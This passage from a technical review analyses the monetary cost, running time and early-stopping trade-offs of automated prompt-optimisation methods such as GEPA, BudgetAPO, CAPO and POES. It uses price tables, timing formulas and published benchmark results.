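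The rest of the spread comes from what researchers count. Many count only calls to the subject model. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't fully capture the cost of reflecting on failures, writing candidates and choosing between them. *Beyond Prompts* (2026), a study of agents that use tools, gives separate totals for the subject model and for all calls made during the search. Its main configuration cost $142 per run counting all calls, though that search could change parts of the scaffold besides the prompt.

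Leaving the optimiser out of a run's cost is reasonable only if its share is small. In the TREC experiment, the optimiser accounted for 44% of APO's cost and 37% of PromptAgent's, although *MoMHa* (2026) calls the optimiser's usage negligible next to the tokens spent on testing candidates.

Even those shares are too low, because Shi and colleagues didn't count the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 wrote before each new prompt. They don't report its length, but their figures imply a price of roughly $2.20 per million output tokens. If DeepSeek-R1 wrote 5,000 tokens of reasoning per call, GRACE's 80 optimiser calls would add about $0.90, for a total of $3.70. APO's 574 optimiser calls would raise its total from $3.60 to about $9.90. The omission therefore understates the cost of every method, but it understates APO's much more than GRACE's.

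Most totals also exclude the final test after the search. In *MoMHa*, GEPA used 3.6 million tokens to test candidates during the search and another 5.6 million in a final evaluation on 12 models. By contrast, *MoPrO-SD* (2026), which optimises prompts for judging whether a text supports or opposes something, includes the final test in its counts. An evaluator would pay for a final test anyway, but the search can make it more expensive by producing a long prompt. ACE's final playbooks averaged about 36,000 tokens, and the subject model has to read the whole playbook with every test question.

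Ignoring discounts makes a search look more expensive than it needs to be. In *Prompt Smart, Pay Less*, Choudhari, McIlwraith and colleagues (2025) optimised prompts for sorting travel products on Viator, a booking site. They ran ten rounds of ten prompts for each destination and added up the optimiser's and subject model's tokens, without allowing for caching or batch discounts. Their prompts averaged about 1,300 tokens and the product descriptions about 185, so a provider could have cached nearly 90% of a typical input. Dumitrescu and colleagues calculated that caching reduced ReAPO's total cost from $17.40 to $13.90. They couldn't do the same for GEPA because its logs don't record cached tokens.

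Failed and repeated searches are another hidden cost. Shi and colleagues reran experiments whose results looked anomalous, but their cost table covers a single run of each method. Dumitrescu and colleagues also tested five business tasks, and on one of them, routing customer requests, both GEPA and ReAPO returned the seed prompt. If one search in five fails this way and all searches cost the same, each improved prompt costs on average 25% more than a single search.

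The totals cover only charges for using models, so they also leave out staff time. GEPA, for instance, used feedback functions written by hand for each public benchmark. If a search costs $10, a few hours of an engineer's time could easily cost more.

### The same searches at late-2026 prices

The next table multiplies the token counts of three searches by list prices from October 2026. It assumes that one model plays both roles and that there are no discounts. GPT-4.1 Mini costs $0.40 per million input tokens and $1.60 per million output tokens, and GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10 and $0.50. The prices for GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are the same as in the earlier worked example.

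| Search | Tokens in / out (millions) | GPT-4.1 Mini | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoPrompt, the 2025 estimate | 5.0 / 3.0 | $6.80 | $2.00 | $40 | $200 |
| GRACE on TREC | 7.2 / 1.2 | $4.80 | $1.32 | $26 | $132 |
| GEPA on AIME-2025 | 4.5 / 9.9 | $17.70 | $5.41 | $108 | $541 |

The EvoPrompt search would cost slightly more with GPT-6.1 Sol than the 2025 estimate for GPT-4.1. With GPT-6 Astra, it would cost a third less than with Claude Opus 4. A developer can choose GPT-6 Luna for a product because of its low price, but an evaluator testing what Astra can do has to run Astra, at least for the final test.

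These figures may well be too low for a reasoning model, because they are based on the original answer lengths. In the GRACE search, the subject model wrote about 60 output tokens per call. If GPT-6.1 Sol wrote 1,000 tokens per call, the 14,400 calls would produce 14.4 million output tokens, and the search would cost about $160 instead of $26.

### Sharing the cost between models

An evaluator could save money by running the search on a cheap model and using the resulting prompt on an expensive one, or by using the prompt from one search on several models. Either approach works only if the prompt also helps models it wasn't optimised for.

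Shi and colleagues tested this on five reasoning tasks. Prompts that GRACE had written for DeepSeek-V3 raised GPT-4.1's average score from 74.3% to 80.2%. Running the search on GPT-4.1 itself raised the average to 93.8%, so the transferred prompts gave less than a third of that gain. Dumitrescu and colleagues had better results when they moved ReAPO's prompts from GPT-4.1 Mini to Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model. On HotpotQA and LiveBench-Math, the transferred prompts did about as well as prompts optimised for Qwen. On AIME-2025, however, they scored 65%, compared with 72% for the prompts optimised for Qwen.

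A forecasting experiment at Metaculus, a site that collects predictions about future events, had mixed results too. Wilson, an engineer there, ran a prompt optimiser on 112 questions and tested the best two prompts on another 230. A model that always answered 50% would score 0, and the Metaculus community's forecasts scored 38.8. With GPT-4.1, the original prompt scored 15.0 and the optimised prompts scored 21.5 and 19.7. GPT-4.1-nano, a smaller model, improved from −6.4 to 11.7 with the better of its two optimised prompts. With DeepSeek-R1, the optimised prompts scored 16.3 and 18.1, below the original's 20.3, although the margins of error overlapped.

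Wilson then tried the two GPT-4.1 prompts on four other models. The prompts beat the original on GPT-4.1-nano and o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, but did worse than it on DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Wilson doesn't report what the searches cost. The results suggest that an evaluator who reuses a prompt should also test the original one on each new model. With a test set of 230 questions, this adds 230 calls per model, far fewer than most of the searches in the table used.

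## How long does a run take?

Published searches have taken from a few minutes to more than 13 hours, and the slowest were not the most expensive. Cost depends on the total number of tokens, while running time depends mainly on how many steps have to wait for an earlier one to finish. Sending 300 validation calls at once costs the same as sending them one by one, but takes only about as long as a single call. Rounds must run one after another, because the optimiser needs the results of one before it can start the next.

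### A formula for running time

Suppose the evaluator can run $W$ calls at once and each takes time $t$. A search with $R$ rounds then takes

$$T = b_0\,t + \sum_{i=1}^{R}\left(t_{\text{opt}} + b_i\,t\right),$$

where $t_{\text{opt}}$ is the time the optimiser takes to write a prompt, $b_i$ is the number of batches of calls in round $i$, and $b_0$ is the number of batches needed to validate the seed prompt. In GEPA, every round has at least two batches, however large $W$ is. The parent prompt's answers must come in before the optimiser can rewrite it, and the candidate can only be tried after that. Full validation adds another $V/W$ batches, rounded up.

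The search priced earlier had 100 validation examples, 30 rounds and ten accepted candidates. If ten calls run at a time, it needs 10 batches to validate the seed prompt, 60 for the minibatches and 100 for the accepted candidates, or 170 in total. If 100 calls run at a time, it needs $1 + 60 + 10 = 71$ batches.

Response times vary widely between models. In *Large Language Models as Amortized Pareto-Front Generators for Constrained Bi-Objective Convex Optimization* (2026), GPT-5.2 Instant took about six seconds to answer a mathematical problem, while reasoning models took minutes. The next table assumes six seconds for a short answer, two minutes for long reasoning and one minute for each rewrite.

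| Calls at once | Batches | Short answers | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 170 | 47 minutes | 6 hours 10 minutes |
| 100 | 71 | 37 minutes | 2 hours 52 minutes |

The search costs the same in both rows, about $4 with short answers and $107 with long reasoning. Running ten times as many calls at once makes the long-reasoning search only about twice as fast. Running more than 100 at once wouldn't help, because no step makes more than 100 calls. Real searches would take somewhat longer than the table shows, because a batch isn't finished until its slowest answer arrives.

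A search that makes more calls can take less time. EvoPrompt's largest searches made about 22,000 calls, including those for the initial population, but had only ten rounds. Such a search would take about 32 minutes if it ran 100 calls at a time, each answer took six seconds, and it wrote all ten new prompts in a round at the same time. That is slightly less than the GEPA search in the table, which makes 1,280 calls.

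### Run times on hosted models and on local hardware

Dumitrescu and colleagues timed GEPA on six benchmarks, with GPT-5 as the optimiser, GPT-4.1 Mini as the subject and up to 50 attempts running at once. The six searches took 20 hours 29 minutes in total. The AIME-2025 search took 7 hours 16 minutes, while the LiveBench-Math search took 1 hour 21 minutes with the same budget of 1,839 attempts.

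Two things probably explain most of that gap. In the runs with GPT-4.1 Mini in both roles, the models wrote nearly four times as many tokens per attempt on AIME-2025 as on LiveBench-Math. AIME-2025 also has a much smaller validation set, so the same budget allows more rounds. Each minibatch has only three questions, so most of the 50 slots go unused during the minibatch steps.

Dumitrescu and colleagues' own method, ReAPO, took 5 hours 20 minutes for all six benchmarks and 46 minutes for AIME-2025. It makes few rewrites and tests each one on the whole training set, which is much better suited to running in parallel. The researchers launched both methods from the same computer but couldn't control how quickly the provider responded, so small differences between the times mean little.

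Searches can be much slower on an evaluator's own hardware. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) tested two open-weight reasoning models on Apple computers with M3 Max chips. The four main GEPA searches each made between 430 and 1,220 calls and took between 6 hours 10 minutes and 13 hours 25 minutes. The computer running one of the models, Qwen3.8-27B, handled only one request at a time, so a search on it took roughly the number of calls multiplied by the response time. The longest search, on HotpotQA, returned the seed prompt unchanged, as did an earlier pilot that started from a carefully written prompt and took almost ten hours.

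The response time can also change as the search revises the prompt. On a set of competition maths problems, GEPA's final prompt for Qwen told the model to put its answer in a box and avoid exhaustive searches, and the average response time fell from 143 to 99 seconds. On HotpotQA, the optimised prompt for the other model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, increased the average response time from 15 to 22 seconds without improving the score.

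### Writing several prompts at once

GEPA's original loop writes one prompt per round. In *Batching the Reflective Optimization Loop*, Zhang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) extended it to write several, which they call parallel proposals. In each round, GEPA picks $P$ parents from its pool, draws $N$ minibatches for each and runs all the minibatches together. The optimiser then writes $P \times N$ rewrites in parallel, and GEPA screens them together. Those that beat their parents go through full validation, also in parallel.

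Writing four prompts per round doesn't make the search four times as fast, because full validation becomes more frequent. If each candidate passes the screen with probability $a$, the chance that at least one of $k$ candidates passes is

$$q_k = 1-(1-a)^k.$$

With one prompt per round on LiveBench-Math, 17% of rounds led to full validation. For $k = 4$ the formula gives 53%, which is what the researchers observed. They estimate the speedup as

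$$\frac{T(1)}{T(k)} \approx \frac{k\,(L_{\text{step}} + a\,L_{\text{val}})}{L_{\text{step}} + q_k\,L_{\text{val}}},$$

where $L_{\text{step}}$ is the time for the rewriting and minibatches in a round and $L_{\text{val}}$ is the time for full validation. With $k=4$ and $a=0.17$, the speedup would be close to 4 if validation took almost no time and about 1.3 if it took nearly all of it.

With a budget of 5,000 calls, using two parents and two rewrites of each per round reduced the number of rounds from 219 to 45 and the running time from 7.7 hours to 4.1, a measured speedup of 1.9. The average round therefore took about five and a half minutes instead of two. With 16 prompts per round, the searches on LiveBench-Math and HoVer ran three to four times as fast as the original loop. Total spending stayed between $12 and $16 regardless of the number of prompts per round, so the evaluator would save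 hours without paying noticeably more.

Test scores also rose with parallel proposals. On LiveBench-Math, the original loop scored 68.9% and the parallel version 72.1%. The gain on HoVer was larger, at 11 points, from a starting score of 49.0%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that adapting to the validation set less often makes the search less likely to overfit it. But these are the best results from several settings, and the best setting was different for each task. An evaluator choosing a setting in advance should probably expect a smaller gain. The speedup is better supported, since it follows from how the loop works and the measured times match the prediction.

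### Learning from more examples per rewrite

Another way to reduce the number of rounds is to show the optimiser more transcripts in each round. The project site GEPA (2026) acknowledges that the default of three transcripts per round can mean hours of work on a large dataset. For example, learning from 300 unusual cases could take more than 100 rounds.

*Combee* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tested larger minibatches on Formula, a set of financial calculations, using DeepSeek-V3.1 through a commercial host. With five examples per minibatch, one pass through the training data took 56 minutes, and the final prompt scored 85.7%. With 80, the pass took seven minutes, but the score fell to 77.1%. The optimiser tended to keep general advice and lose specific lessons, even though all the text fitted within its input limit.

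Their solution, also called Combee, divides the lessons from a large minibatch into small groups, has a model combine the lessons in each group, and then combines the results. Each lesson is included twice, so it has a second chance of being kept. Combee scored 85.7% in just under eight minutes. When Li and colleagues applied it to ACE, the playbook method, on agent tasks, training time fell from 86 minutes to 7 and the cost barely changed ($1.62 and $1.67).

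A moderate increase in minibatch size gave most of the benefit without the extra software. With 25 examples per minibatch, GEPA took 14 minutes on Formula and scored 85.5%. On a second financial task, increasing the minibatch from 5 examples to 25 also cut the running time by more than three quarters, with no loss of accuracy.

### Leaving full validation until the end

Even when GEPA proposes prompts in parallel, it has to finish validating the accepted candidates before starting the next round. In *Explore More, Validate Less*, Zhou and Cheng removed that wait by splitting the search into two stages. The first stage builds a pool of 100 prompts without any full validation. It picks up to five parent prompts at a time and runs each one on 15 training questions. It then draws five groups of three from each parent's saved answers, each with at least one mistake, and the optimiser writes a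 new prompt from each group. A candidate that beats its parent on the three questions in its group joins the pool and can become a parent.

The second stage chooses 20 prompts from the pool for full validation, without writing any new ones, and returns the one with the best score. Zhou and Cheng tested two ways of choosing. One takes the seed prompt and 19 others at random. The other starts with five random prompts, then uses a small neural network to choose the remaining 15, favouring those that look promising and differ from the ones already tested.

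The experiments used Nvidia A100 graphics processors and two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B. Each model served as both subject and optimiser. The table compares the version that chooses at random with 20 rounds of GEPA. Both used 20 full validations. Times are in minutes. SuperGPQA contains graduate-level multiple-choice questions, and BIG-Bench Extra Hard contains difficult reasoning problems.

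| Model | Benchmark | New method: build + validate | Total | GEPA: build + validate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | SuperGPQA | 54 + 54 | 108 | 86 + 57 | 142 |
| Llama | LiveBench-Math | 220 + 36 | 255 | 287 + 37 | 325 |
| Llama | IFBench | 39 + 43 | 82 | 46 + 41 | 87 |
| Llama | BIG-Bench Extra Hard | 173 + 76 | 250 | 367 + 79 | 446 |
| Llama | HotpotQA | 16 + 15 | 31 | 25 + 19 | 45 |
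| Qwen | SuperGPQA | 87 + 52 | 140 | 64 + 64 | 128 |
| Qwen | LiveBench-Math | 113 + 48 | 161 | 114 + 46 | 160 |
| Qwen | IFBench | 35 + 47 | 82 | 34 + 52 | 86 |
| Qwen | BIG-Bench Extra Hard | 285 + 100 | 385 | 359 + 63 | 422 |
| Qwen | HotpotQA | 33 + 9 | 42 | 52 + 9 | 61 |

GEPA took between about 45 minutes and 7.4 hours. The new method was faster in eight of the ten comparisons, and its total time was 19% lower. Building the candidates took 379 fewer minutes in total, while validation took 14 minutes longer. More than half of the net saving came from one case, Llama on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. Zhou and Cheng present the times as a rough guide and don't claim a speedup on matched hardware. Some of their processors had 40 GB of memory and others 80 GB, and they didn't include GEPA with parallel proposals in the comparison.

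Full validation took a quarter of GEPA's total time here, although it accounted for most of the calls in the runs by Agrawal and colleagues. An evaluator may therefore save more time by speeding up the many small steps between validations than by cutting validation.

The faster method also scored higher on average than GEPA, even when GEPA had 30 full validations and the new method still had 20. Averaged over the five benchmarks, Qwen scored 41.4% with the seed prompt, 43.0% with GEPA's prompts, and 45.2% or 45.7% with the new method's, depending on how it chose prompts for validation. For Llama, the averages were 19.4%, 21.3%, and 22.0% or 22.8%. Choosing with the neural network beat choosing at random in only five of the ten cases, so random choice may be good enough.

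### Rate limits and discounted batches

Zhang and colleagues note that users of hosted models can often run many more calls at once, subject to their budget and the provider's rate limits. These limits cap the requests or tokens an account can use per minute. Keeping 100 six-second calls running at once takes 1,000 requests per minute, while 100 two-minute calls take only 50, so a search with short answers is more likely to reach a limit on requests.

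A rate limit of 500 requests per minute instead of 1,000 may hardly matter for a single GEPA search. Each full validation of 100 examples would take about 12 seconds instead of six, and the small minibatches would be unaffected. But the EvoPrompt search with 22,000 calls would need at least 44 minutes for its calls instead of 22. Rate limits also restrict how many searches an evaluator can run at once.

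Providers charge less for batch processing (half price at OpenAI), but the evaluator has to wait for the results. In the 30-round example with 100 calls at a time, the evaluator would have to wait 71 times. If each batch took an hour, the search would last about three days, and if each took a day, about ten weeks.

As a compromise, the evaluator could use the discount only for full validation. In the long-reasoning example, that would save about $45 of the $107 and require 11 slow waits. The two-stage method suits batch processing better. If it chooses prompts at random, none of the 20 full validations depends on another, so the evaluator can submit them together and wait once. If it uses the neural network, each of the last 15 choices depends on the scores before it, so most of that advantage is lost.

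## How much does stopping early save, and what can it miss?

A prompt search can waste calls by scoring a bad prompt on more examples than necessary, or by continuing after it has stopped finding better prompts. In the best-documented case, dropping weak prompts early cut the number of evaluations by 44% without clearly harming the final score. Stopping the whole search early is riskier. It often saves less than you would expect from the number of skipped rounds, and a search that has stopped improving by chance may still find a better prompt if it continues.

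### When to stop scoring a weak prompt

GEPA can drop a candidate after three questions. CAPO, developed by Zehle and colleagues, gathers more evidence by racing prompts against each other. The researchers split 300 validation examples into ten blocks of 30. All the prompts, old and new, answer the first block. CAPO then compares them in pairs and drops any prompt that is significantly worse than more prompts than the round will keep. The remaining prompts answer the next block. The race ends when few enough prompts are left or the blocks run out, in which case CAPO keeps the prompts with the best averages.

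Each comparison is a paired t-test, a statistical test of the differences between two prompts' scores on the same examples. CAPO uses a significance level of 20%, much looser than the usual 5%, and doesn't correct for making many comparisons. Both choices make mistaken results more likely, but a single mistake can't eliminate the best prompt, because several other prompts would all have to look better than it by chance.

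Across five tasks and three models, racing saved between 22% and 59% of the evaluations. On AG News, where the task is to sort news stories by topic, a round with Llama-3.3-70B used about 250,000 input tokens without racing and about 100,000 with it. A budget of 5 million input tokens was enough for more than 70 rounds with racing, compared with 19 without it.

Those extra rounds didn't improve the final prompt. With racing, CAPO scored 88.8% on AG News and 73.7% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Without it, CAPO scored 89.2% and 75.0%, but differences this small could be chance. Racing did produce reasonably good prompts sooner. An evaluator should probably use the saving to spend less rather than to run more rounds.

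*TRIPLE* (2024) treats the choice between prompts as best-arm identification, a problem named after slot machines, in which a gambler with a limited number of pulls tries to find the machine that pays best. Here each prompt is a machine and each subject-model call is a pull. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) groups TRIPLE with CAPO because both decide during the search how many examples to test each prompt on.

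Sequential halving is a standard solution to such problems. It drops the worse half of the prompts at each stage and tests the rest on more questions. Suppose an evaluator has 16 prompts and 320 calls. The evaluator tests all 16 on five questions, the best eight on ten more, the best four on another 20, and the last two on another 40, so each stage takes 80 calls. The two finalists are then tested on 75 questions each, compared with 20 if the calls had been split equally among all the prompts. The method is weakest at the first cut, which permanently removes a good prompt if it does badly on its first five questions.

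*CRAFT* (Kumar, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) goes further and leaves most candidates untested. It searches for prompts that are accurate and short. Each round, it writes up to 48 new prompts but tests only eight, each on part of the validation set. It chooses these eight by their length and an optimistic estimate of their accuracy. New prompts have no results yet, so the rule favours the shortest of them. Preferring short prompts makes sense for a company that will pay to run the prompt millions of times, but it suits an evaluator less well, since many of the most useful optimised prompts are long.

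### Changing which examples the prompts answer

An example that every prompt gets right, or every prompt gets wrong, costs a call and does nothing to separate them. POES, the method that Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Select Smarter, Not More*, introduced, looks for more informative examples as the search goes on. It borrows item response theory from educational testing, where examiners use it to estimate how hard each question is and how able each student is. If prompt $p$ has ability $\theta_p$ and example $i$ has difficulty $b_i$, the chance of a correct answer is

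$$\Pr(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_p-b_i)}}.$$

POES estimates these values from all the results so far and gives priority to examples whose difficulty lies between the abilities of the two leading prompts. It also favours a varied set, to avoid testing only date questions, for instance. After two or three rounds with random examples, it changes at most five of its 20 examples per round. If the best score doesn't rise for two rounds, POES keeps running but changes examples more freely, in case the old ones no longer distinguish between good prompts.

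On four reasoning and maths tasks, searches with POES averaged 95.5%, compared with 79.5% for a fixed random set of 20 examples and 86.9% for the best competing method. POES used about 17% more tokens than the random set (797,000 compared with 684,000), although the paper gives the difference as 6%. Any saving must therefore come from using fewer examples. In a separate batch of searches, POES with 20 examples per round scored 87.5% and used a third fewer tokens than POES with 30, which scored 85.7%.

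The scores were also unstable between those two batches. POES with 20 examples averaged 95.5% on the four tasks in one batch and 87.5% on the same tasks in the other. That 8-point gap is nearly as large as POES's lead over the best rival. POES had the highest average across 36 tasks, so it probably helps, but how much is uncertain.

Changing the examples also makes it harder to tell when to stop, because scores from different rounds are no longer directly comparable. The same prompt can score lower if the questions get harder.

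### How many examples each prompt needs

Liu and colleagues take the opposite approach in their method, BudgetAPO, which chooses one set of examples at the start and uses it for the whole search. It first runs the seed prompt on 16 examples and measures $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the scores. The average over $s$ examples has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{s}$, so reaching a target error of $\tau$ takes

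$$s = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\tau}\right)^2$$

examples. The default target is 0.10, or ten percentage points, and BudgetAPO never uses fewer than 10 examples or more than 30.

On SuperGPQA, the graduate-level multiple-choice benchmark, $\sigma$ averaged 0.48, for which the formula gives 23 examples. On StackEval, where the model has to follow up to 20 instructions at once and gets partial credit, $\sigma$ was 0.23. The formula gives five examples for that value, so the minimum of ten applies. For any test marked simply right or wrong, $\sigma$ can't exceed 0.5, so the formula never gives more than 25.

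Every extra example leaves less of the budget for trying new prompts. BudgetAPO spends 16 calls on the first measurement and $s$ calls on scoring the seed prompt again. It then tests two candidates per round on $s$ examples each. With a budget of 250 calls, the number of complete rounds is

$$T = \left\lfloor \frac{250-16-s}{2s} \right\rfloor.$$

For $s=10$ this is $224/20$, or 11 complete rounds. For $s=25$ it is $209/50$, or 4 complete rounds. The evaluator can score 22 candidates roughly or eight more precisely.

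Testing every prompt on the same examples makes the comparisons more accurate at no extra cost. If some of the examples happen to be hard, they are hard for both prompts, so part of the effect cancels out when the scores are compared. With $\sigma=0.48$ and ten examples per prompt, the difference between two prompts has a standard error of about 21 points if they are tested on different examples. If they are tested on the same examples and their results have a correlation of 0.6, the standard error falls to about 14 points.

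Liu and colleagues tested these choices on Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model from Google, using seven benchmarks. The full method averaged 71.6%, compared with 70.2% when it drew new examples every round and 69.8% when it used 20 examples for every benchmark. Most of that 1.8-point drop came from HotpotQA, whose questions require several documents. On the other six benchmarks, adapting the number of examples raised the average score by only about 0.6 points.

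The HotpotQA result may be luck. BudgetAPO's three standard HotpotQA runs on Gemma all used ten examples and averaged 74.3%. In another experiment, the researchers raised the target error to 0.20, which also led to ten examples in every run. The search was therefore identical, but the average was 60.9%. The trade-off between precision and rounds follows from arithmetic, but these experiments only weakly support this particular formula.

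### What a patience rule saves

The simplest rule for ending a whole search is patience: stop after a set number of rounds without improvement. If $b_t$ is the best validation score after round $t$ and the patience is $m$, the search stops at the first round where

$$b_t = b_{t-m}.$$

With a patience of 3, a search whose last improvement came in round 5 stops after round 8.

Suppose a search spends 300 calls on validating the seed prompt and then plans 20 rounds of 20 calls, or 700 calls in all. If it stops after round 8, it has used $300 + 8\times20 = 460$ calls. It has skipped 60% of the rounds but saved only 240 calls, or 34%. More generally, if $F$ is the number of calls before the first round, $n$ the number per round, $R$ the planned number of rounds and $r$ the number completed, the share of calls saved is

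$$\frac{(R-r)\,n}{F+Rn}.$$

Reducing the initial validation from 300 examples to 30 would save 270 calls, more than stopping 12 rounds early. After that reduction, stopping 12 rounds early would save 56% of the remaining calls.

The saving in time is closer to the share of rounds skipped, because the initial calls can run in parallel but the rounds must run one after another. Suppose each call takes two minutes, each rewrite takes one, and 100 calls can run at once. The 300 initial calls then take six minutes. Each round takes five minutes if half its calls test the old prompt before the rewrite and the other half test the new one afterwards. Stopping after round 8 of 20 cuts the search from 106 minutes to 46, a saving of 57%.

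At the GPT-6.1 Sol prices used in the earlier worked example, the 240 calls cost about 50 cents with short answers and $20 with long reasoning. An evaluator therefore has little reason to risk stopping early when answers are short.

Some searches seem to level off. Kumar and colleagues extended CRAFT from eight rounds to 12 on two datasets, one about harmful content and one about emotions in text. The best score rose quickly at first, flattened around round 8, and then went up and down without a steady gain. This supports a limit of about eight rounds for that method on those tasks, but gives little guidance for a method that tests more or fewer candidates per round.

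### How noise creates false plateaus

A plateau can mean that the search cannot produce a better prompt, or that it produced one but the scores did not show the improvement. On SuperGPQA, a score from ten examples has a standard error of about 15 points, which is larger than most of the improvements a search needs to detect.

Suppose a candidate's true accuracy is five points higher than the current prompt's, and the two give different results on 20% of questions. The candidate alone is right on 12.5%, and the current prompt alone is right on 7.5%. If both answer the same ten questions, the candidate scores higher only 49% of the time. Otherwise it ties or loses, and a search that requires a higher score rejects it. An equally accurate candidate would still score higher 35% of the time.

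We should therefore expect a few rounds without a gain even when there is more to find. If each round has a 30% chance of an accepted gain, the chance of three failures in a row is $0.7^3 = 0.343$, so a search with a patience of 3 would stop too early about a third of the time. A search with three gains still to find faces this risk before each one.

| Patience | Chance of quitting before the next gain | Chance of quitting before the third gain |
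|---|---|---|
| 2 rounds | 49% | 87% |
| 3 rounds | 34% | 72% |
| 5 rounds | 17% | 42% |
| 8 rounds | 6% | 16% |
| 10 rounds | 3% | 8% |

The table assumes a constant 30% chance of a gain. That chance usually falls as the prompt improves, so long waits become more likely and later gains are easier to miss. More patience also uses more calls when there is nothing left to find. Eight wasted rounds at 20 calls each add up to 160 calls.

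Liu and colleagues print the accepted prompts from four BudgetAPO runs on Gemma, so readers can check how a patience rule would have affected the runs. The HotpotQA run had 11 rounds and accepted new prompts in rounds 3, 4 and 9. Its validation score rose from 46.9% to 48.6%, then 64.0%, then 71.4%. With a patience of 3, the search would have stopped after round 7, saving 80 of its 246 calls but missing the last gain. With a patience of 2, it would have returned the seed prompt.

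On MBPP+, a set of short Python programming tasks, the search accepted prompts in rounds 1 and 5, the last round the budget allowed. A patience of 3 would have ended the search before round 5, saving 42 of 247 calls. It would have missed only a small gain, from 71.4% to 76.2%, or one more task out of 21.

Noise can also produce a false gain. In the StackEval run, the optimiser proposed the same prompt, word for word, in rounds 1 and 2. The prompt scored 76.6% the first time and 82.0% the second, because the subject model's answers vary between attempts. BudgetAPO accepted the copy as an improvement. A false gain like this restarts the patience count, so the search runs longer than it should. It also raises the score that later candidates must beat. The prompt reached 82.0% partly by luck, and no candidate in the remaining nine rounds beat that score.

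An evaluator could guard against this by scoring the current best prompt again on new examples before deciding that the search has stalled. Doing this in every round takes many calls, and a similar variant lowered BudgetAPO's score by 1.4 points. A single check just before stopping would take only 10 to 25 calls.

### BudgetAPO's results with 250 calls

The main experiment by Liu and colleagues, published in October 2026, is the most detailed test so far of how well prompt optimisation works with few model calls. It compares six search methods on seven benchmarks and five open-weight models, which have 8 billion to 120 billion parameters. Each combination ran three times, for 630 runs in total. Every search started from the same seed prompt, "You are a helpful assistant.", and could make at most 250 calls to the subject model. Calls to the optimiser, another open-weight model called GLM-5,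 didn't count towards this limit.

The comparison included GEPA, OPRO, MIPROv2, GrIPS (which makes small edits to a prompt's wording) and aPSF (which divides a prompt into parts and improves them one at a time). Scores in the table are averages over the seven benchmarks.

| Subject model | Seed prompt | BudgetAPO | GEPA | Best of the other four | BudgetAPO seed returns | GEPA seed returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
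| Gemma-4-31B | 65.6% | 71.6% | 67.1% | 68.9% (aPSF) | 5% | 71% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.8% | 65.2% | 60.1% | 63.8% (MIPROv2) | 10% | 81% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 64.3% | 67.4% | 66.1% | 66.2% (MIPROv2) | 24% | 90% |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 58.1% | 61.4% | 58.5% | 60.4% (OPRO) | 14% | 90% |
| Ministral-8B | 48.2% | 52.0% | 47.8% | 50.7% (OPRO and aPSF) | 14% | 95% |
| **All five** | 59.0% | 63.5% | 59.9% | 61.5% (OPRO) | 13% | 86% |

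BudgetAPO came first on all five models, and its lead over each of the other methods was statistically significant. It improved on the seed prompt by 4.5 points on average, though the median run gained 2.5. The average gain ranged from about 12 points on HotpotQA to less than one on MBPP+. HotpotQA's grader takes off points for extra words, so a prompt that asks for only the shortest possible answer can raise the score a lot. The second-best method varied by model, so an evaluator who avoids BudgetAPO can't assume that the best alternative on one model will be the best on another.

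The searches sometimes produced worse prompts. Of the prompts that BudgetAPO rewrote, 13% scored more than a point below the seed prompt on the test. MIPROv2 and aPSF never return the seed, and their figures were 27% and 30%. A search that returns the seed at least leaves the evaluator with a prompt no worse than before.

GEPA returned the seed prompt in 86% of its runs, largely because its budget often ran out during the first step, which is scoring the seed prompt on the validation set. On five of the seven benchmarks, Liu and colleagues gave GEPA 300 validation examples but a budget of only 250 calls. Those five benchmarks account for 75 of its 105 runs, and so probably for 75 of its 90 seed returns. The other two had 150 validation examples, which left 100 calls for the search.

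The comparison therefore shows that GEPA is a bad choice when its validation set is larger than the budget, but not how it would do on 250 calls with a validation set of 30 or 50 examples, which an evaluator with a small budget could easily choose. OPRO and MIPROv2 are fairer comparisons because they don't need the long first step, and BudgetAPO beats them by two to two and a half points on average.

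BudgetAPO also made most of its progress early. In the 91 runs that improved the validation score, stopping at 125 calls would have halved the cost and kept, on average, 75% of the final validation gain. That average includes runs like the one on HotpotQA, where the search found a valuable prompt late.

Part of the missing quarter might not be worth much. Liu and colleagues took up to 13 prompts from each of 35 searches and compared their validation scores with their scores on questions the search had not used. The typical rank correlation was only 0.20, where 1 means the two scores put the prompts in the same order and 0 means the orders were unrelated. The prompt that BudgetAPO selected still beat the average of its pool on the new questions, by a median of 1.7 points.

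### What larger budgets add

Liu and colleagues also ran new searches at each of several budgets. They tried all six methods on GPT-OSS-20B with 100 to 500 calls, and BudgetAPO and GEPA on Gemma with up to 1,000. The table shows average test scores.

| Call budget | GPT-OSS-20B, BudgetAPO | GPT-OSS-20B, GEPA | Gemma-4-31B, BudgetAPO | Gemma-4-31B, GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.9% | 59.2% | 68.4% | 66.6% |
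| 150 | 67.0% | 59.3% | – | – |
| 250 | 65.2% | 60.1% | 71.6% | 67.1% |
| 300 | 66.2% | 60.0% | 71.5% | 66.9% |
| 350 | 66.4% | 64.3% | – | – |
| 500 | 65.2% | 65.1% | 71.2% | 69.6% |
| 1,000 | – | – | 71.6% | 71.9% |

BudgetAPO gained almost nothing from a larger budget. On GPT-OSS-20B its best result came at 150 calls, and later changes look like noise. On Gemma it gained three points between 100 and 250 calls, then stayed flat up to 1,000. BudgetAPO accepts a prompt only if its validation score is higher, so a longer search can raise that score but never lower it. The extra validation gains evidently didn't carry over to new questions.

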